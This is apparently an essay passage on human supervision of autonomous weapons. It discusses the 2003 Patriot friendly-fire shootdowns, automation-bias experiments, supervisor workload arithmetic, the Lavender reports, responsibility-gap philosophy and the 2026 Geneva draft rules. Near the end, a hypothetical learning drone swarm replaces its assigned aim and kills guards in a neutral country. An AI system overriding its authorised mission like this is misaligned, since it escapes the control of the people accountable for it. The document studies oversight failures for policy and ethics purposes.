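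A veto works only if all five conditions are met. If each is met nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the chance that all five are met is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the supervisor would stop about six wrongful attacks in ten. In practice the failures tend to occur together, because a busy supervisor notices late, understands less and is more inclined to defer to the machine. The average success rate may therefore be higher than 0.59, but the rate during the worst hours of a battle will be much lower.

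### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but can only veto shots in automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded request for an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they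 fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

The battery crew had followed their rules of engagement, and the British board of inquiry found many other causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably in the power supply. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had also learned in training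 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the battery crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

These people had notice, some time and full control over the launch, but no independent source of information. MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot control station shows the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. Someone who has only the icon can check whether it meets the rules, but not whether the computer's conclusion is correct.

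After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (named in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*), was killed.

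An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure, so he gave an order he thought was preparatory, without realising that it would start an attack. The extra step had slowed the system down, but it helped only people who remembered what it did.

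The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that IFF had worked very badly, as years of exercises had suggested it would, and that air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". It also criticised the operating protocol, which was "largely automatic", and found that operators had learned to trust the software. That protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in thirty days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. As with the classifier on the busy road, even a very low error rate was likely to lead to a mistake eventually, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Here, the mistake would be hitting a friendly aircraft.

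The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage. But the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

### From operator to monitor

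Hawley had warned about this in 1992, in a working paper on automation in air defence. Someone who monitors a machine has little to do for hours, then has seconds to work out what is in the sky, which people who track aircraft themselves all day already know. General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

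Skills also fade when people stop using them. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Yet a monitor arguably needs to know more than an operator did, because the monitor must understand both the air battle and the software. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even though official policy counts the crew as human control.

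Bode and Watts found the same shift in other air defence systems. They catalogued 28 systems and looked closely at four that had brought down civilian or friendly military aircraft. As designers handed more tasks to the machine, the human role moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving operators with a few tasks that were extremely hard to do well. Bode and Watts also think these systems have quietly set a low standard for acceptable control, while diplomats in Geneva debate what the standard should be. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, so such a standard could spread widely.

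Their four cases are all failures, so they help show how supervision breaks down but are poor evidence of how often it does. Estimating that would also require cases in which an operator stopped a wrongful shot, and those rarely lead to an inquiry.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents cannot show how much people defer to machines in general, so researchers have run experiments. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds,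 saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. In the statistical model, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

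However, switching is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and they would have averaged 2.5 by tossing a coin. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to accept advice from software that has supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who defers too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up that gets closer to that question, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

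| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the more useful measure of automation bias because it counts only rounds in which the advice was wrong. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it had not (4.6 per cent).

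The last row probably exaggerates distrust of AI, because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, leaving the cadet nothing to change. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues count. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from ordinary confidence in one's own answer.

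A supervisor can also cause deaths by rejecting correct information from the machine. By one account, the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded a correct identification from the Aegis system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A supervisor who simply learned to distrust the machine would make more errors of this kind.

The results are encouraging but do not prove that training works. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. They were also better at the task from the start, although the two groups' results still differed after a statistical adjustment for this. The cadets were not under fire. Participants in both groups gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas the Patriot crew saw the machine's answer first, which may well make deference stronger. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a threat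 that the machine fails to report.

### Forty engagements in ten minutes

Good judgement takes time. If a system proposes forty engagements in ten minutes to one supervisor, the average time for each is

600 seconds ÷ 40 = 15 seconds.

A supervisor who has ten minutes to review forty engagements has an average of fifteen seconds for each. That might be enough time to glance at a picture of a tank in an open field, but not to ask another unit whether it has a vehicle there. If a proper check takes a minute, the supervisor can check ten engagements and has to approve the other thirty without a check, block them or let them wait.

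Even fifteen seconds is optimistic, because engagements do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, some come in bunches and have to queue. Let *s* be the length of a check in seconds, and *ρ* = *s*/15 the share of the supervisor's time that checks take up. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

*ρs* / 2(1 − *ρ*).

| Length of check | Share of time in use | Average wait | Wait plus check |
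|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 40% | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 67% | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 80% | 24 seconds | 36 seconds |

These long-run averages are somewhat too high for a ten-minute burst that starts with an empty queue. Still, if engagements arrive every fifteen seconds on average and the supervisor spends twelve seconds on each, the average time from arrival to decision is 36 seconds, including the wait in the queue. A weapon that strikes after twenty seconds unless vetoed would often strike before the supervisor had looked at the engagement.

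The same arithmetic applies to one person supervising many drones, but the supervisor also loses time at each switch working out where the next drone is and what it is looking at. If that takes five seconds, a fifteen-second slot leaves ten for the decision. A second supervisor doubles the time available for each drone, but armies often adopt autonomy partly to need fewer people.

Software that finds targets faster also adds to the supervisors' workload. Kahn and colleagues describe how an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data to identify targets. Using it, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If the number of proposed targets stays the same and a hundredth of the staff handles them, each person has a hundred times as many to consider.

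### When the link fails

A remote supervisor also depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, so designers have to choose what the weapon does when it loses the link. If it holds fire, the enemy can disable it by jamming, but if it continues its mission, the supervisor can't veto an attack while the link is jammed. An army that is losing drones to jamming will be tempted to change the setting from hold to continue, and the change would not be visible from the outside.

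One compromise is to make the weapon abort unless it regularly receives a signal confirming that the supervisor is still connected. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second and needs this signal every ten seconds. It can travel up to 300 metres after the link fails before it aborts. A shorter interval reduces that distance but makes the drone abort more often because of harmless gaps in reception.

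A link can also work too slowly. Scharre points out that even when a person can intervene, a failure isn't corrected immediately, because the signal takes time to travel and the person takes time to understand what is wrong. And a link that carries only the command to stop is of little use if the supervisor can't see the target. The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado could control its missiles, but they lacked a link that might have told them whose aircraft it was.

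### Approval in name: the Lavender reports

Fortune (2024) noted that most warnings about AI in war concerned weapons that fire by themselves, but its article was about an Israeli system that does not fire weapons. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a report in +972 magazine, described software that had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers approved the targets and the armed forces carried out the strikes, so a person was in the loop at every stage.

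According to passages quoted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers general permission early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the software had chosen someone or examine the underlying intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on a target, just to make sure it was a man.

Checking only that a target is male catches the software's mistake if it has marked a woman, but not if it has marked the wrong man. The check also doesn't show who else would die. That mattered a great deal here because The Conversation describes reports of another system that alerted the military when marked men returned home, often to their families. At twenty seconds each, one officer could approve 1,440 people in an eight-hour shift.

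The Israeli military rejected this account in an April 2024 statement. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that military directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the claim about seconds. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they think it likely that the first accounts were wrong and that the number of errors depended on how much confidence commanders required before an attack.

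Outsiders cannot settle this, because a directive does not show what officers did under pressure and one source's habits may not have been common. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was choosing a threshold for everyone on the list, and an officer who later approved a name could do little about a threshold that was too low. Evaluating any approval rule therefore requires knowing how often the approver says no, and on what information. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether an approver who accepts nearly everything has excellent software or isn't checking it.

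### Training, displays and slower procedures

After 2003, the American army added oversight of Patriot crews' decisions to fire, included incidents like the shootdowns in its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley welcomes these changes but found in 2017 that they had not gone far enough. Training was not much longer, and the army still moved people to other jobs before they were really proficient. In tests, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

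He thinks crews need practice on difficult cases instead of rote drills, so that they learn when to trust the system and when to check it. Some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, achieve this wariness, but it takes years and often requires a culture of their own. Bode and Watts similarly regard strict training as necessary but not sufficient.

Displays can help if they encourage people to check the software's output. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs did this, while overly simple explanations could increase misplaced trust. They also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Making software more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching its errors. Airports deal with a similar problem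 by occasionally projecting images of weapons onto the X-ray pictures of harmless bags, which keeps screeners alert and identifies those who are not. Air defence crews could practise with false tracks in the same way, preferably while their launchers are disarmed.

Another easy measure is to ask people to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. It would have done little for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had almost no information apart from the machine's answer, but it suits an analyst who can look at a picture of a vehicle before seeing the software's label.

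The Tornado case gives the clearest support for slower procedures, because waiting would probably have corrected the error. The F-18 case shows that a delay also has to be simple enough for people to understand under stress. After the second shootdown, the air force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that war, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft, but no more ballistic missiles came either. Hawley objects that such missiles leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat.

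Human supervision can cause deaths as well as prevent them. An article in War on the Rocks argues that having a person in the loop sometimes makes a system perform worse, as with fast-acting ship defences, and Hawley accepts that the same can happen in a large missile attack. Requiring human approval is easiest to justify when a mistaken attack would be disastrous and a delayed one only inconvenient. This is true of most attacks on vehicles and buildings, but not of defence against an incoming missile.

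### Wrong targets, sudden shots and changed aims

Supervisors are most useful when a weapon has picked the wrong target and there is time to check. In the earlier example of the drone in the busy district, the classifier matched 19 military vehicles and 19.6 civilian ones. Suppose a supervisor with a good picture and a minute for each match rejects 80 per cent of the civilian vehicles and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the military ones. About 18 military and 4 civilian vehicles remain, which raises the share of attacks that would hit a military vehicle from 49 to 82 per cent. If the supervisor is rushed and rejects only 30 per cent of the civilian vehicles, the share is 57 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much a supervisor can help and how much that help depends on time.

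A supervisor has much less chance of stopping a shot that a weapon starts itself, because they may have only a few seconds to react. The Patriot crew had a minute and still made the wrong decision. Some weapons, including Patriot, let a person abort after launch, but the F-18 case shows that this option may be of little use to someone who doesn't yet know that anything has gone wrong. People have more influence over weapons that fire on their own by deciding when and where to use the automatic mode than by watching the screen once it is on.

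A supervisor who has plenty of time can still miss a change in the mission's aim, like the officer who approved strikes on supply trucks one by one when the drones were meant to be protecting a bridge. If a new officer takes over partway through such a mission, strikes on trucks will seem normal to them from the start.

Someone has to review the mission as a whole to notice that it has moved away from the original order. A display could compare the strikes so far with that order and raise an alarm when the mix of targets changes, and a second officer could check every hour whether the attacks still serve the commander's purpose. Even with these checks, a veto over strikes would not be enough, because a mission can also change without an attack. When drones in a swarm leave the radar they were sent to watch because a task-allocation auction has given them other work, no request for approval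 appears on the supervisor's screen, since leaving is not a strike.

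## Who is responsible when the weapon made the choice

The officer who faced a reprimand over the F-18 shootdown may not have deserved it, but the army board could at least consider whether a particular person was to blame. Some philosophers argue that using weapons with more autonomy would be wrong because nobody would deserve the blame for the harm they caused. The best-known version of this argument is in Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), a philosophy article with the same title as Article 36's policy paper.

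### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that this is not a malfunction. The machine has full information and a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. His argument that nobody could fairly stand trial in the pilot's place runs roughly as follows:

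1. A war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. We cannot fairly hold the programmers responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander who sent it responsible either.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. Using such a weapon in war is therefore wrong.

Sparrow bases Premise 1 on respect. He thinks we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who did it and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to find a responsible person.

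For premise 2, he points out that programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the buyer then takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Premise 3 is harder to defend, because we do blame commanders when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that blaming the commander would be fair if autonomy only made a weapon less predictable. But he argues that if the machine really chooses its targets, the commander's orders influence what it does but don't determine it.

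Sparrow argues that the machine itself can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer. If its suffering moved us as a person's does, it would count morally as a person. Sending it to war in place of a soldier would then save no one, because we would have to mourn its loss as we would a soldier's.

Sparrow sees a grey area between simple tools and full moral agents, where a system is too independent for its users to be responsible for what it does but not developed enough to be responsible itself. He places child soldiers in this area. He concedes that existing weapons are well below it and raise the same questions as other long-range weapons. His argument is therefore conditional, since it concerns machines that nobody has built.

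### Deaths that nobody is to blame for

Engineers already build things that will occasionally kill someone without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the example of a bridge. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because making it strong enough would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

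Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level". For an autonomous weapon, this level might, for example, allow one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants. Governments would set the level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to keep within the conditions it assumes. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame.

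This sounds callous, and the civilians never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller answer with a comparison of policies, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, and a government can change the odds.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
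| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of the rest. Policy G makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G. The soldiers who stay at home are like the people who no longer face any risk, and the enemy's civilians are like those whose risk falls.

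A force with autonomous weapons must expose civilians to a lower risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows.

This is a good reply to a strict version of premise 1, but the first condition is harder to meet than it looks. An army that no longer risks its own soldiers may attack more often. If each operation is half as dangerous to civilians but the army carries out three times as many, *r*₂ is 1.5 times *r*₁. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that these weapons may make war more likely but treat this as a separate objection. Someone would also have to count the dead honestly, since a single death can't show whether a weapon is within its tolerance level.

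Their reply is also closer to Sparrow's position than it first appears. If a ministry approves a weapon knowing that about one attack in a hundred will hit a civilian, its officials have accepted that risk and can be made to defend their decision. Although nobody chose to kill their relative, a dead civilian's family can then learn who accepted the risk, which is part of the answer Sparrow thinks they deserve.

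### Agent or tool

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that an autonomous weapon either is a moral agent or isn't, with no grey area in between. If it isn't, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If no reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure. But if the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does, and it may also have rights, so reprogramming it or sending it to war could wrong it.

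Robillard thinks software that selects targets is a set of human decisions in another form, morally no different from an office full of people following the same procedures. He also warns that talk of a responsibility gap could encourage designers and officers to stop asking whether they were at fault.

Robillard's division between agents and non-agents is too simple as a general claim. Ten-year-olds are agents in some respects and not in others, and a future machine could logically be somewhere in between too. But children are partial agents because they have wants and plans of their own. A drone that compares a shape with a threshold has neither, and a person set that threshold. Robillard therefore seems to be right about premise 2 for present weapons, although his general reason for it is wrong.

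A practical difficulty remains, which a reader raised in a comment on Robillard's post. Even if someone is always responsible in principle, it may be impossible to work out who. Suppose a contractor labelled some tractors as tanks, an engineer set the threshold slightly low, a tester skipped the snow trials, and a commander sent the drone out in January. Each mistake was small and perhaps harmless without the others. The tracing condition for human control could fail here too. But having several people who each did something slightly wrong is a different problem from having no one responsible, and investigators deal with the former after most air crashes.

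### Answering for what one cannot predict

Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers gives a reason to doubt premise 3. Simpson and Müller point to the Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group that abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. They think its leader, Joseph Kony, is obviously responsible for the killings those children carried out. Similarly, an adult who gives a learner driver the keys to drive alone is negligent, and the learner's partial competence does not excuse the adult. On this view, a weapon's unpredictability makes the commander who releases it responsible.

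Kony is a slightly misleading example because he wanted people killed. The learner driver is better, since the adult may have hoped for a safe journey. The adult didn't choose to hit the cyclist, but is to blame for letting an unfit driver onto the road. In the same way, the commander is to blame for taking an unreasonable risk, and not as if they had ordered the attack on surrendering soldiers. Sparrow could reply that this leaves no one responsible for the decision to kill those soldiers. That is true, but most people would say that someone was responsible for the cyclist's death, even though no one was responsible for a decision to kill the cyclist either.

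The reply fails if the commander had no reasonable way of knowing the risk. Devitt's chapter on advance control directives gives the usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person decided freely, knew enough to foresee the consequences, and was able to act on their decision. She uses the term "cooked apples" for soldiers who don't meet these conditions because they play a minor role in a complex system. They are sane and well-meaning but can take the blame for the whole system, as the officer in the F-18 case arguably did. An armed force that wants to hold commanders responsible therefore has to give them the test results, the training and a real option to refuse the weapon.

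### Accepting responsibility in advance

If it is unclear who should answer for an autonomous weapon's unpredictable behaviour, the people who design, develop or deploy it could knowingly accept responsibility for whatever it does, including harm that nobody intended or foresaw. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit", which Chomanski (2023) explains in *A Moral Bind?*. Those who accept responsibility would need to understand the system and justify each use by its risks and benefits. Their institution would need procedures for audits and for making amends.

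The gambit is a limited answer to Sparrow, because Taddeo and Blanchard would allow it only for non-lethal uses, such as destroying equipment. It is also unclear whether volunteering makes blame fair, since someone who offers to go to prison for a neighbour's crime does not become guilty of it. Accepting responsibility in advance works better as a promise to investigate, explain and compensate, which is worth having even if the person who made it did nothing wrong.

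Chomanski doubts that armed forces would keep the promise. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, but an investigation found no violation of law, and nobody was punished. Chomanski argues that the American military justice system gives commanders little reason to pursue such cases, especially if their own conduct is in question.

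He also fears that armed forces might become too cautious if they enforced responsibility strictly. He compares them to the American drug regulator, which gets blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a useful one. In the early 1980s its reviewers were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, but a supervisor refused to sign because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer might likewise leave a life-saving weapon unused. This is possible, but the Kabul case suggests that too little accountability is the more pressing danger. People decided on that strike, so keeping the decision with humans does not ensure that anyone answers for it.

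The advance directive that Devitt borrowed from medicine is more specific than the gambit, because the commander approves particular actions instead of accepting whatever happens. To understand what they are signing, commanders would rehearse with the system in simulations that slow down fast weapons and speed up slow ones so that a person can follow each decision. A commander who received only selected facts would not be morally responsible for the directive, just as a misinformed patient has not really consented to an operation.

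Devitt reports a large body of evidence that advance care directives, the medical model, often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways that nobody discussed. War is hardly more predictable than illness. There is also a moral difference, because commanders make decisions about other people's lives rather than their own bodies, as patients do. Devitt answers that commanders also face risks, including prosecution and lasting guilt, but this doesn't mean the people near the target have consented.

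She does identify one advantage over medicine, which is that a weapon cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from its authorised actions. This assumes engineers will build it that way, which is reasonable for a weapon with fixed limits but would not hold for one that could rewrite its mission.

### Blame, guilt, command and compensation

Sparrow discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but a person can be morally to blame without being guilty of a crime, and a state can owe compensation even when nobody is to blame. These kinds of responsibility differ mainly in what they require of someone's state of mind.

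| Kind | Who bears it | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Anyone who contributed | Intent, recklessness, or carelessness about a foreseeable harm |
| Criminal guilt for a war crime | An individual | Usually intent and knowledge; some courts accept recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A superior with effective control of subordinates | Knew or should have known of their crimes |
| State liability | The state | None in general, though some rules depend on what an attacker expected |

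Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if they meant to cause the harm or were aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, in cases of attacks on civilians. An officer who deliberately releases a drone to kill villagers is therefore guilty however autonomous the drone is. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long had doctrines for people who direct others to do wrong. Careless users are a harder case because they may deserve serious blame without being war criminals.

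Command responsibility does not close this gap. Under that doctrine, a commander who should have known about the danger can be liable, but only for crimes by subordinates, and a machine cannot commit a crime because it has no intent. The doctrine would cover a general who ignored reports that officers were firing autonomous weapons at civilians, but not a general whose weapon malfunctioned.

State liability is the easiest to establish. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation if it breaks the rules. Establishing liability doesn't require identifying the engineer who set the weapon's threshold. However, the article doesn't require a state to pay for an accident that broke no rule, although its government can choose to. Compensation also doesn't punish any individual.

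### A lorry, a helicopter and a fuel depot

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack army lorries, using an approved profile, and it strikes a farmer's lorry of the same shape, killing the driver. The commander was reckless if he or she knew the test figures and sent the drone into the busy district from the earlier example, where about half the matches were civilian. A prosecutor might even argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. If the commander sent it to the nearly empty area, where one match in a hundred was civilian, the death may be an accident of the kind that Simpson and Müller would tolerate. Premises 2 and 3 are weak here, because people chose the profile, the threshold and the district. Premise 1 is a problem only for the few deaths that happen even when everyone has taken proper care.

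In the second case, an officer sets an air base's defence gun to automatic during an alert. The alert ends, but nobody switches the gun back, and the officer is posted elsewhere. Nineteen days later a medical helicopter comes in fast and low. The gun shoots it down, though nobody at the base expected the gun to fire that day.

Premise 3 is now stronger, at least for the officer who activated the gun. That officer could not have known about this helicopter and was no longer there to stop the gun. The fault lies in omissions. The handover notes were missing a line, the relief officer didn't check the setting, and a superior never ordered a routine inspection. The people involved may all deserve some blame, but criminal guilt is unlikely because none of them meant to harm anyone or knew that the gun was on. Command responsibility doesn't apply either, since no subordinate committed a crime.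 If the attack broke the rules on precautions, the state would owe compensation.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign as the time between the decision and the death grows, and more people may become involved in that time. Machine agency does not cause this difficulty, because a forgotten mine with a pressure fuse, which makes no choices, would raise it too.

Finally, suppose a commander sends a swarm to suppress one radar. Its software learns during the mission and can set its own goals. The swarm begins to attack the enemy's fuel supply and destroys a depot in a neighboring neutral country, killing six guards. As far as anyone knows, no existing weapon could do this.

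Premises 2 and 3 are strongest here, because the programmers did not write this aim and the commander ordered something else. With the lorry or the gun, a commander could at least list the kinds of strike that might occur and ask whether each would be acceptable, but nobody can write such a list for a weapon that may replace its own aim. A directive signed in advance would not help, because it depends on the weapon staying within its authorised actions. Simpson and Müller conjecture that engineers and operators lose the control needed for responsibility when a system can decide on its own ends.

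The loss of foresight is a real difference, but contrary to Sparrow's conclusion, the case against whoever released a weapon gets stronger as the weapon becomes less predictable. If the people who approved the swarm knew that it could replace its goal, they were reckless to release it with live warheads. If they didn't know, they should have found out. Only a failure that thorough testing could not have revealed would leave nobody to blame.

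To show that nobody is responsible, Sparrow must also claim that the swarm's choice replaces the human choices, as a grown child's choice replaces the parents'. For that, the machine would need goals that are its own in a fuller sense than a score someone wrote or a pattern it learned from data. No current weapon is close to having such goals, and software could change a mission disastrously without them. Premise 4 applies equally to the swarm and the gun, since neither can suffer punishment.

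The neutral country would in any case hold the state that launched the swarm responsible. That state's government might say, perhaps truthfully, that no minister or general had wanted the attack. If other states accepted that excuse, a government that did want such an attack would have a reason to buy the same software and use the same excuse.

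## How existing and proposed rules treat the three cases

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose targets, start attacks or change their mission, so a state that uses one is accountable for it under the general law of armed conflict. The closest thing to special rules is a set of non-binding "elements of an instrument" that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva adopted by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the elements as a possible step towards treaty negotiations.

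The elements went through many drafts. One draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), is dated 18 December 2025 and contains most of the provisions that states later argued about. States changed much of it in the last week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) covers that week in transcripts that speech-recognition software produced and that the UN does not treat as official records.

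### Which weapons the Geneva text covers

The December draft described an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening in those tasks. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report on the version states adopted, quotes that version as covering "one or more" weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force and without human intervention.

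The word "can" matters because many weapons have both manual and autonomous modes. Israel and Greece preferred to describe components that operate together "to identify, select and engage", which ties the definition more closely to the system's purpose. Britain, Norway, Canada and others wanted to keep "can". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded on the last day that the test is what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended.

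On this reading, a manufacturer cannot take a weapon outside the definition by changing how it describes the weapon. If the Kargu-2 could select and strike targets by itself in 2020, the definition would still cover it despite its maker's later statements about an operator pushing a button. It is less clear whether the definition covers a drone that has the camera, the processor and the classifier but needs a software update before it can attack by itself. A state that wanted to keep such drones outside the rules would say that they are not yet capable of doing so.

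The word "identify" causes another problem. The American and ICRC definitions are based on selecting and engaging targets, and the Geneva text adds identifying them as a third task. Suppose an intelligence officer labels ten vehicles as tanks, and a munition then picks the three it will strike. If a weapon has to perform all three tasks to count as autonomous, a state could argue that this munition doesn't, because a person identified the targets. The words "work together" solve this problem only when another machine identifies the vehicles, because the two machines can then count as one system. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) reports that the ICRC proposed its own wording on these critical functions in September 2025, and that delegations discussed it on the last day of that month's session.

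### A chosen target at an unknown moment

The Geneva text excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair explained that these people must have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they have named only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in the class to strike, the text covers the system. The American directive draws nearly the same line. The Geneva text would exclude the skeets that a pilot releases over a particular tank column, but it would cover LOCAAS, searching 62 square miles for anything that looks like a missile launcher.

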